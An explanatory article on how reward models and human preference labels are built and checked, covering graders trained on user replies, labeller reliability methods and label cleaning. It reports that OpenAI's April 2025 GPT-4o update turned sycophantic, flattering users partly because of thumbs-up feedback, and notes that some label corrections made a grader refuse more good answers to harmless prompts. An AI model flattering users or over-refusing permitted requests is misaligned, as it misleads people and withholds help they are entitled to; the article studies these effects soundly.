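When a grader scores a response within a conversation, its input is all the earlier messages followed by the response. The earlier messages are included because they can affect how good the response is. For example, "feed the sourdough starter twice a day" is good advice for most people but useless to a user who has just mentioned going away for two weeks.

A developer who wants one score for the whole conversation can combine the scores of its responses. Averaging them can hide one dangerous answer among nine good ones. Using the lowest score avoids this, but it tends to make long conversations look worse because they contain more responses that could score badly.

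Users' replies can provide labels for several responses in one conversation, without a paid labeller. Suppose the chatbot tells someone to throw away their sourdough starter, and the user replies, "That's wrong, mine smelled like this last year and recovered." The chatbot apologises and recommends regular feeding. The user asks what flour to use, gets an answer, and writes, "Thanks, that's really helpful." The complaint is evidence about the first response and the thanks are evidence about the third, while the question about flour is weaker evidence about the second.

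Two 2024 projects, *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* and *WildFeedback*, had already collected this kind of evidence from real conversations. *WildFeedback* used complaints to rewrite poor responses and trained a chatbot directly on the resulting preference pairs. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach produces no grader, so it can't score responses to new questions.

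Peng and colleagues trained a grader on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They first examined 10,000 user replies. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. They then had an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sort replies into five categories:

- explicit rejection
- correction of an error
- neutral or ambiguous
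- positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question
- explicit satisfaction.

The model classified replies as neutral unless it had strong evidence for another category. Peng and colleagues relabelled about 12,000 neutral replies as positive because they were close to a positive reply and on a similar topic. They discarded the remaining neutral replies, leaving about 186,000 labelled responses.

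The grader reads the conversation and the response but not the user's reply, because no reply exists yet when it scores a new response. It estimates the probability that the response belongs above each of level 1 (rejection), level 2 (correction) and level 3 (engagement). If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 1 plus their sum, or 2.7. If the user's reply showed engagement, the response should be above levels 1 and 2 but not above level 3, so the loss is −ln(0.9) − ln(0.6) − ln(0.8) = 0.84. Adding the probabilities to get a score treats the levels as evenly spaced, but the training loss does not.

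The larger of the two graders, with eight billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, well below the 95.1 of the best conventional reward model in the comparison. But it led on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a grader can ignore superficial features such as length and style, scoring 69.7 to the best conventional model's 62.8. With the same amount of data, a grader trained on replies from ten times as many people consistently did better.

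User replies can be misleading about safety, because people often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the total. The corrections prevented a strong bias against refusals, raising the accuracy of their four-billion-parameter grader from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts where the chatbot should refuse. However, they also made the grader reject more good answers to harmless prompts, lowering its accuracy on those prompts from 97.0% to 72.0%.

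A follow-up question is also ambiguous evidence, since people ask one both when an answer interests them and when it confuses them. Peng and colleagues tested whether their scores were comparable across conversations by using them to predict users' reactions to 948 other responses, and the scores did much better than those of conventional reward models. But the labels in that test came from the same sorting process as the training labels, so the result doesn't show how often a satisfied user got a good answer.

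### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is simpler than a written reply, but it has the same problem. Thumbs data was one part of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it published a fuller account that described the role of the thumbs data more specifically.

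OpenAI still considered the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a small change in how reward signals are weighted can make a flattering answer outrank a frank one, even if the main signal's scores stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the main grader scores the frank answer 0.6 points higher, while a grader trained on clicks scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.28. With weights of 60% and 40%, it loses by 0.04.

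OpenAI thought that other changes in the update, including changes to memory and fresher data, might also have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report results from removing only the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

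OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the user data look good. User clicks can still be one signal of whether a model is ready under such a policy.

### Written rubrics or training on choices

A developer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for an LLM judge to apply, such as "states the answer early" or "every step follows from the last". A rubric is easy to read and change, and people can debate its criteria. A grader trained directly on choices can pick up preferences that nobody managed to put into words, but it is much harder to inspect.

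*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 317 million real-world judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories, acceptances of academic papers and decisions to merge code. For each of 42 tasks, the researchers used several automated methods to find criteria that predicted people's choices. They then compared a model given only the scores on those criteria and the results of simple computer checks with a model that was also given the full text.

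In predicting votes for short stories, the rubric scored 0.665 and the model trained on the full text scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rubric's improvement over guessing was about 57% of the full-text model's. Some of the full-text model's lead came from features unrelated to quality, and correcting for those lowered its score towards 0.73. At 0.73, the 57% would rise to about 72%, which still leaves a substantial gap.

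Spangher and colleagues tried to close the gap by improving the rubrics. Increasing the number of story criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that further searching would add almost nothing. Better instructions added at most 0.05 across the tasks, and they estimated that an ideal judge would add at most about 0.03.

The gap varied by field. Rubrics captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law overall, although some individual tasks fell well short. They captured between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. For Reddit votes on jokes, they captured about 85%, which was more than the researchers had expected. Rubrics tended to predict the choices of expert editors and prize juries better than those of large groups of voters.

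When a rubric and a trained grader picked different winners, people's choices matched the trained grader's pick more often. In these disagreements, the trained grader was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric when predicting which papers would be most cited, but only 1.4 times as often when predicting which answers to mathematics questions would be accepted.

None of this makes the trained grader a better judge of quality. Citations partly reflect fame and fashion, and votes partly reflect who happened to be reading. In mathematics, automatic correctness checks predicted poorly which answers people accepted, while criteria such as clarity did better. A grader trained on those choices may learn what readers find satisfying, so a developer who wants correct proofs needs a separate check. Spangher and colleagues searched for misleading features and corrected for the ones they found, but a bias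 they missed would be hard to distinguish from a real preference that people can't explain.

They recommend measuring the gap before choosing. If the gap is small, a rubric will probably do and has the advantage of being readable. If it is large, a developer can train on choices or leave the decision to people. The approaches also combine well. In most of their work, the full model received the rubric scores along with the text, so it could use the stated criteria and learn what those criteria left out.

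### How trained judges age

A trained judge learns from the responses available at the time, but then has to grade responses from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as those models improve. They sorted open models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Every test pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, so one response was objectively better.

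The researchers trained three language models as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges trained on weaker models' responses were less accurate on stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training new judges on the stronger models' responses raised accuracy on those responses in every case, by up to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine new judges were more accurate on the stronger models' responses than on the weaker models', which suggests that the stronger models' responses were not simply harder to grade.

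New judges graded older responses about as accurately as the old judges did, with differences ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. A developer may also be able to update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. In a smaller test using DPO, the researchers continued training the old judges on stronger responses. When grading stronger responses, two of the three then came within a point of the accuracy of a judge trained on those responses from scratch, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

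Judges also usually did worse on questions they had not seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points, even when the responses came from the same group of models. Testing a judge on new answers to old questions may therefore overestimate its performance. A regular check needs recent responses to recent questions, with reference labels that did not come from the judge.

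## Measuring how well each labeller performs

A company that pays for labels wants to know each labeller's reliability, the estimated probability that a given label from that person is correct. Few labels can be checked against a known answer, so the company has to use indirect evidence. The four common kinds of evidence detect different faults.

| Evidence | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
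| Check questions, which are hidden questions with known answers | Careless clicking | Poor judgement on harder questions |
| Repeated questions | Answers that change between one showing and the next | A bias the labeller applies every time |
| Agreement with other labellers | People who answer unlike their colleagues | A bias that most labellers share |
| Review by a senior labeller | Mistakes that take expertise to spot | The reviewer's own biases, and every label the reviewer has no time to read |

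Suppose a labeller always picks whichever response has headings. Repeating questions won't reveal the habit, because the labeller gives the same answer each time. Measuring agreement with colleagues reveals it only if they don't share the habit, and the same is true of review by a senior labeller or anyone else. A check question can reveal it only if the response with headings is the wrong answer.

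### Check questions

A good check question has an answer that is certain and looks like ordinary work, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. If careful people would split evenly between two responses, picking the "wrong" one doesn't show that a labeller was careless. If labellers can recognise the checks, they can take care over those and rush the rest.

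The researchers find suitable check questions by running a reward model over unlabelled pairs of responses and keeping the pairs where it predicts people's preference with the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets they tried, the prediction matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred check questions, and suggest that experts filter the reward model's selection.

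That filtering matters because of the circularity problem. A reward model that has learned to favour headings may, with high confidence, score a worse response above a better one because it has headings, and careful labellers would then fail the check. Questions chosen for high model confidence also tend to be easy, so passing them is better evidence of attention than of expertise.

The researchers tested the second criterion on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person picked the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. The checks looked like any other pair for half the people, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone knew that passing earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

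People who passed the ordinary-looking checks got 92.2% of the other seven questions right, and people who failed them got 81.1%. For the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking checks separated good labellers from worse ones more clearly, by 11 points against 7, but with 45 people in each condition that difference could easily be chance. People who failed still answered about four in five questions correctly, so discarding all their work would lose many correct labels.

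### Labellers who know about the checks

Checking more answers should make an assessment more accurate, but labellers can adjust their effort in response. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this with a principal–agent model, a standard economic model of one party paying another for effort it can't observe. In the model, the company estimates a labeller's effort from n check questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is above a threshold. The labeller knows this rule and chooses how hard to work.

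If effort were fixed, the chance that a good labeller fails through bad luck would fall exponentially as the number of questions, n, grows. For example, if the chance were 1 in 100 with 25 questions, it would be about 1 in 100 million with 100 questions.

However, a longer test also makes the result more predictable, which helps a labeller who wants to save effort. Suppose the company wants work that would score 95% and sets the threshold at 80%. With hundreds of check questions, a labeller can ease off until they score a little over 80% and still collect the bonus almost every time. To prevent this, the company has to raise the threshold towards 95%, and some labellers who work as hard as the company wants will then fail through bad luck.

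In the simplest version of the model, the error in the estimate is about 1/√n, and the threshold has to sit about √(log n) such errors below the effort the company wants. Leaving constants aside, going from 25 to 100 questions widens that margin only from 1.8 errors to 2.1, whereas with fixed effort and a fixed threshold it would double. The chance that a labeller working at the desired level fails therefore shrinks only in proportion to

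1/√(n log n)

Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 divides it by about 2.4. The researchers also prove that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate in every situation their model covers.

A company can instead pay in proportion to the average score. Its loss from not observing effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no payment scheme can improve on that rate. But proportional pay sets no clear minimum standard. Both analyses assume that labellers understand the scheme well enough to fine-tune their effort, which is more plausible for experienced labellers than for new ones.

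### Expert review and repeated questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare expert review with repeated questions. In their model, a labeller judges some fraction of the pairs attentively and chooses at random for the rest. The company wants to distinguish a labeller who is always attentive from one who is attentive, say, 80% of the time.

When the pairs are close calls, it is hard to tell attentive labellers from less attentive ones by expert review. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer Response A, and the expert has the same chance of choosing it. A fully attentive labeller will agree with the expert 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A labeller who is attentive 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random will agree 56.4% of the time, and one who always guesses will agree 50% of the time. Distinguishing 58% from 56.4% takes a great many reviewed labels.

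In three of the four datasets the researchers examined, most pairs of responses were close calls. They calculated that even a reviewer who knew exactly what share of people preferred each response would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to reduce the risk of misjudging a labeller to a reasonable level. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that assesses labellers weekly would have to review several hundred labels per person. A company that can afford this could pay its expert reviewers to do the labelling instead, although it would then need a way to check their work.

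Repeating questions avoids the problem because it compares each labeller's answers with their own earlier ones. If an attentive labeller gives the same answer to a repeated pair 95% of the time, a labeller who is attentive 80% of the time gives the same answer 86% of the time. This nine-point gap is much easier to detect than one of 1.6 points. In this model, repeats are more informative than review whenever attentive labellers agree with their own earlier answers more often than they agree with the expert. That would hold here even if attentive labellers contradicted themselves 25% of the time, the rate Xu and Jurgens cite.

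This advantage depends on careless people answering at random. Someone who saves effort by always choosing the longer response will pass every repeat. Repeats are a cheap way to find erratic labellers, but a company still needs expert review or reference labels to check whether consistent labellers are right.

### Ordinary users

Chatbot users also supply labels, for example when ChatGPT shows them two responses and asks which they prefer. A company can't easily give them check questions or repeats, because users write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than careless users, who will choose it about half the time.

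Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's response in 74% of comparisons. Over 50 comparisons, an attentive user would choose it about 37 times, a careless one about 25 times, and someone who pays attention half the time about 31 times. The method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It uses that guess to estimate each user's attentiveness, updates the guess from those estimates, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

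The choices alone aren't enough to determine how much better the stronger model is. A user who picks it 60% of the time might always pay attention when the models are nearly equal in quality, or might pay attention only a fifth of the time when they differ greatly. Cai and Li therefore suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to measure the gap, so even this method needs some reference labels.

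Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. They then trained a chatbot on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Compared with training on everyone's labels, this raised the chatbot's win rate over its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter gave no improvement when both responses came from the same model. A very large gap in quality between the responses makes careless users easy to spot, but the chatbot learns less because the weaker responses are so poor. Cai and Li got their best results with the 74% gap, although the 98% gap gave the same win rate.

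Real users may be harder to judge than simulated ones. Someone who carefully and consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove a real preference.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several people label the same items, a company can estimate their reliability from how often they agree. Raw agreement, or Cohen's kappa, treats every colleague as an equally good standard of comparison. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a more discriminating method for patient records, where the true answer is often unknown. Their method estimates the answers and the labellers' error rates together:

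1. Start with a provisional probability for each possible answer, usually the share of labellers who chose it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate from them how often each labeller is right.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labellers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a labeller with a reliability of 0.9 chooses Response A, two labellers with reliabilities of 0.6 choose Response B, and the two responses were equally likely to be better beforehand. The first labeller is right nine times for each error, so their choice counts 9 to 1 in favour of A. Each of the others is right 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times for each error, so together their choices count 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 in favour of B. The combined odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, in favour of A, so A has a 0.8 probability of being the better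 response even though the majority chose B. When the method next estimates reliability, it counts this item as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first labeller and 0.2 for each of the other two.

The full method estimates a table of error rates for each labeller, known as a confusion matrix, instead of a single reliability score. For each true answer, the table holds the probability of every answer the labeller might give. For preference pairs, this can reveal that a labeller favours one position. For example, a labeller might be right 95% of the time when the first response is better but only 70% when the second is. Toloka, a data-labelling company, offers the method as ready-made software.

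### When a shared bias looks like reliability

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes this method as "a popularity contest for labels". The method assumes that labellers make their errors independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that, once the true answer is fixed, one labeller's answer should reveal nothing more about another's. If two labellers agree more often than chance, the method can therefore attribute this only to both tending to be right.

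Suppose five labellers judge 100 pairs, and the response with the tidier layout is correct in exactly half of them. Three labellers always choose the tidier response, so they are right 50% of the time. The other two ignore layout and are right 90% of the time. The three always form a majority, so the provisional answer for every pair is the tidier response. Measured against those answers, the three score 100% and the two careful labellers about 50%. The method therefore treats the biased labellers as perfect and the careful ones as guessing at random. The next round gives the biased group even more weight, and the provisional answers never change.

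Adding some reference labels to the pool may not be enough. Suppose the company knows the correct answers for 20 of the 100 pairs and fixes them in the calculation. The three biased labellers each match 10 of those, plus the provisional answers to all 80 other pairs, which gives them 90%. The two careful labellers each match about 18 of the 20 and 40 of the 80, which gives them about 58%. The biased labellers still look much more reliable. But on the 20 reference pairs alone, they score 50% and the careful labellers score about 90%. A company should also calculate reliability on the reference pairs separately, and treat a large difference from the estimate on all pairs as a warning of shared bias.

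Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge several imperfect tests for a disease without a definitive test to compare them with. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that the tests were independent biased the estimates of their accuracy. Treating a single imperfect test as the truth was much worse. Some statistical models allow for dependence, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst has to know which tests depend on each other. With labellers, that means knowing who shares training, working conditions or a liking for headings, and a company may not know which labellers share a bias it hasn't thought of.

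### Labels without a settled opinion behind them

All these methods assume that a label reflects either a correct answer or the labeller's settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often reflects neither. The paper draws on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that when people were asked the same political question months apart, many gave almost random answers. Such an answer is a non-attitude, which someone without an opinion gives to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can alter it.

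The researchers describe four tests of consistency:

- **Time:** does the labeller give the same answer to the same item on another occasion?
- **Wording:** does the answer stay the same when the question asks for the same thing in different words?
- **Order:** does the labeller still prefer the same response when the two swap places?
- **Related items:** does the labeller take a similar position on different items that involve the same value?

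A labeller can pass all four checks and still interpret the question differently from everyone else. For example, one person might always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups answer the same items.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first test on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, all involving small talk or factual questions. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye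 West is a good role model. Four seemed to be misreadings, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

These categories depend partly on the researchers' judgement that nobody could have a real opinion about a greeting. The sample also contains only inconsistent cases, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The rate of inconsistency is uncertain too, because it was 19.9% of similar pairs in the main PRISM analysis but about 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool.

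For the wording test, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of requests equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One labeller gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these differences may reflect real differences in meaning, since labellers on average rated one version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other.

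A basic version of these tests is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. This number of repeats can expose someone who answers almost at random, but it is too small to rank people who differ slightly. Testing different wordings as well raises the extra cost to between 15% and 25%.

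When labellers have no opinion, collecting more labels won't uncover one. The researchers recommend leaving out small talk and letting labellers answer "cannot judge".

### Whether removing inconsistent labellers corrects the data

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a company removes inconsistent labellers. For this they used a different measure. They took the variance of a person's harm ratings across requests on one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the variance across random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated requests on the same theme similarly.

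The more consistent half of the labellers rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In a simulation that drew five labellers for each request, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some verdicts may change just because the pool is smaller, so a company should compare any such filter with removing the same number of labellers at random.

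Removing inconsistent labellers corrects the data if they were guessing. Guesses average out near the middle of the scale, so they lower the average rating of very harmful requests and make the guessers look permissive. They would also raise the average for harmless requests, so a company can test for guessing by checking whether its inconsistent labellers rate clearly harmless requests as more harmful than other labellers do.

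But the measure can also penalise good judgement, because it compares different requests instead of repeats of the same one. Questions about how a school records grades and what personal details it keeps on its pupils both concern privacy, but the second is more intrusive. A labeller who rates them 10 and 60 may look inconsistent for making a reasonable distinction, while one who rates every privacy question 60 looks consistent. If the two halves differ mainly in this way, removing the less consistent half favours labellers who treat whole topics as harmful, and a grader trained on their labels would probably favour more refusals.

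Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, religion and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Removing inconsistent labellers is therefore unlikely to exclude one demographic group. It could still exclude a point of view, because consistency was strongly related to how harmful people found the requests, with a correlation of −0.65. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness, but leave open whether removing those labellers produces a better reward model.

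The 18.6% shows that the choice of labellers matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which set of verdicts is right. An expert can settle the flipped verdicts that depend on facts. For those that depend on values, the company is deciding whose views count, and it should do so openly instead of leaving the decision to a consistency filter.

### Labellers who use AI or sabotage the work

Some labellers get a chatbot to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train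 AI. Mercor said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The contractors spoke anonymously, and their accounts don't show how common the practice is.

An internal document told contractors who review other people's work not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. It told them to look at the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue, and not to tell people why they were suspected, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The signs reviewers look for include repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Most of these appear only in written comments, so if a labeller copies a chatbot's choice and writes nothing, speed may be the only clue.

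The other kinds of evidence may also miss a labeller who uses a chatbot. A good chatbot will usually answer easy check questions correctly and give the same answer when a question is repeated. If several labellers use the same chatbot, they will share its errors, and the Dawid–Skene method will tend to overrate them.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Repeated questions reveal random choices, but they don't catch someone who always picks the worst response, because that person's answers are consistent. Check questions would catch that person, and Dawid–Skene could still use their labels, because a vote for Response A from a labeller who is right only 10% of the time counts nine to one in favour of Response B. Mixing in random choices, as this contractor did, makes the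 votes less informative.

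## Using labeller performance to improve the grader and clean the data

A company that has estimated its labellers' reliability can use the estimates to improve the grader as well as to manage people. It can give reliable labellers' choices more weight in training, or send doubtful labels back for a second judgement. It can also use reviewers' verdicts to train the grader to score labels directly.

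How useful this is depends on how much harm wrong labels do. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a trained chatbot's win rate by 30%. In the simulation described earlier, training still worked with far more noise, but those errors tended to fall on close comparisons, where choosing the wrong response matters least.

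Wrong labels also make test results unreliable. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked parts of two datasets that researchers use to test how well models translate English into formal logic. About 42% of the reference answers they checked in each dataset were wrong. On one dataset, correcting them raised the same model's measured accuracy from 51% to 74%. A company that tests graders against faulty reference labels could misjudge the graders just as badly.

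### Weighting labels by reliability

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start with the Dawid–Skene method, allowing three answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie. They average each labeller's reliability over the three possible true answers. They then label each pair with its most probable answer, drop the pair if that answer is a tie, and weight the remaining pairs by the strength of agreement among reliable labellers.

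Suppose labellers with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 choose Response A, and one with a reliability of 0.5 chooses Response B. A has 2.0 of the 2.5 points of reliability, or 80%. The method turns this share into an agreement score, s, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split:

s = 1 + 0.8 log₂(0.8) + 0.2 log₂(0.2) = 0.28

The pair's weight in training is then (1 + tanh s)/2 = 0.64. A unanimous pair gets 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, so unanimous pairs count less than twice as much as evenly split ones.

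Huang and colleagues used the weights to train chatbots directly, mostly with DPO and similar methods. A reward model's loss has the same form, so a developer could multiply it by the same weights, but the experiments don't show how much that would help.

They tried two base models, three training methods and two datasets, with three benchmark scores for each combination. Reliability weighting raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and lowered four. In a typical case, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on MultiPref went from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena Hard. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that had failed badly on the HelpSteer2 labels. Weighting raised one SimPO model from 6.1% to 26.1% on Arena Hard, but this only limited the damage from preference training, since the same model had scored 36.9% before it.

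Most of the DPO gain came from re-estimating the labels. Without the agreement weights, the Llama 3 model still reached 45.4%. Re-estimation also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so the method threw out many more unclear pairs. A much simpler filter, which removed the pairs labellers said they were least sure about, reached 45.2%. The full method had a clearer lead on a benchmark that corrects for length (38.3% against 36.1%), but a company that already asks labellers how confident they are should try the simple filter first.

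Reliability estimates are also poor for people who have labelled only a few items. Most of MultiPref's 227 labellers scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues found that those below 0.4 had mostly labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A standard remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average. If average reliability is 0.65, the company can add 20 imaginary labels to everyone's record, 13 of them correct. A newcomer who seems right on one item out of four then scores (1 + 13)/(4 + 20) = 0.58 instead of 0.25. Someone who seems right on 100 out of 400 scores 0.27, because 400 real labels far outweigh 20 imaginary ones.

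The method also requires a record of who made each label. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as one person. The six positions had reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70, but one position may combine the work of many people, so these figures are weak evidence about any individual.

### Estimating whether a single label is wrong

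Even a reliable person makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a flip probability, ε, for each label. They predict it from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the model finds their wording, and the gap between the model's scores for them. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p before allowing for flips, then

P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

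Training maximises the probability of the recorded labels under this formula. It starts with a warm-up period, in which the model learns general patterns before it has time to memorise mistakes, and then alternates between updating the model and updating the flip estimates.

The correction has the most effect on surprising labels, which otherwise have the most influence. Suppose p is 0.1. In ordinary training, the label pushes the scores with a strength of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. If ε is 0.3, the strength falls to 0.11, about an eighth of that. At an ε of 0.5 the label has no influence, and above that it counts as evidence for the other response. The correction reduces the influence of careless clicks, but it equally reduces the influence of a careful labeller who is right where the model is wrong.

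### Relabelling where the grader fails

Instead of discounting doubtful labels, a company can replace them. Liu and colleagues did this for Skywork-Reward-V2 with two kinds of label. People made the gold labels, under a strict protocol, and language models made the much more numerous silver labels. Each round went as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
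2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs in a pool of unverified data, taking more of them if the reward model did badly on the gold pair.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as worked examples.
4. Add the new silver labels, along with any new gold labels from people, and start again.

The number of similar pairs, k, depends on the probability, p, that the reward model gave to the gold label. If p is 0.5 or less, meaning the reward model got the pair wrong or was undecided, k is 8. Otherwise k is 8(1 − p), rounded up. A gold pair with a p of 0.3 adds eight new pairs, one with 0.6 adds four, and one with 0.95 adds one.

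Liu and colleagues judged which pairs were similar by comparing both the conversations and machine-written notes on each pair. The notes give the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what a good response needs. People checked and edited the notes for gold pairs. In step 3, each language model answered several times, and the researchers combined the answers across models so that no single model's quirks would decide a label.

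Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Because every search starts from a gold pair, the method concentrates effort on known weaknesses. If no gold pair resembles a certain kind of question, the grader can be bad at that kind without any new labels being collected for it.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the labelling protocol mattered. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set.

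| Labels added to the starting data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Annotators also saw the machine-written notes | 72.1 |
| Annotators followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much less likely to be. This gives a company with a fixed budget a reason to give labellers more time and better tools, even if that means fewer labels.

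In a related test, relabelling by language models alone added 0.1 points, and giving them gold examples added another 0.9. Human labelling added 2.3. All these figures come from the first round, because running all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long.

### Filtering at scale

For the tens of millions of pairs that remained, Liu and colleagues used the automatic filter mentioned earlier, which keeps a label if their best reward model gives it a probability above 0.5. This was a low bar, since even a label at 0.51, close to a coin flip, would pass. Language models relabelled the pairs that failed the filter, with the help of gold examples.

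They also trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels alone. In a second check, they kept an original label only if this model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with it. About 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting grader, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. An eight-billion-parameter grader trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results strongly support filtering, but a filter that keeps the labels a grader agrees with can also strengthen any bias the grader already has.

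### Training on reviewers' verdicts

An ordinary reward model can score a label only indirectly, by comparing its scores for the two responses. To train a grader that scores labels directly, a developer collects labels that reviewers have marked right or wrong. Each training example contains the prompt, both responses, the labeller's choice and any written reason. The grader estimates the probability that the label is right. It is trained with the same kind of loss as a scalar reward model, but the target is the reviewer's verdict instead of the labeller's choice.

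Such a grader can use evidence that a reward model isn't given. For example, it might learn that reviewers often reject a choice when the only reason given is that the response was "more detailed". The developer could also include the labeller's reliability as an input, but the grader would then tend to score a correct label lower if it came from someone with a poor record. Because the grader is trained to predict the reviewers' verdicts, it will also learn their mistakes.

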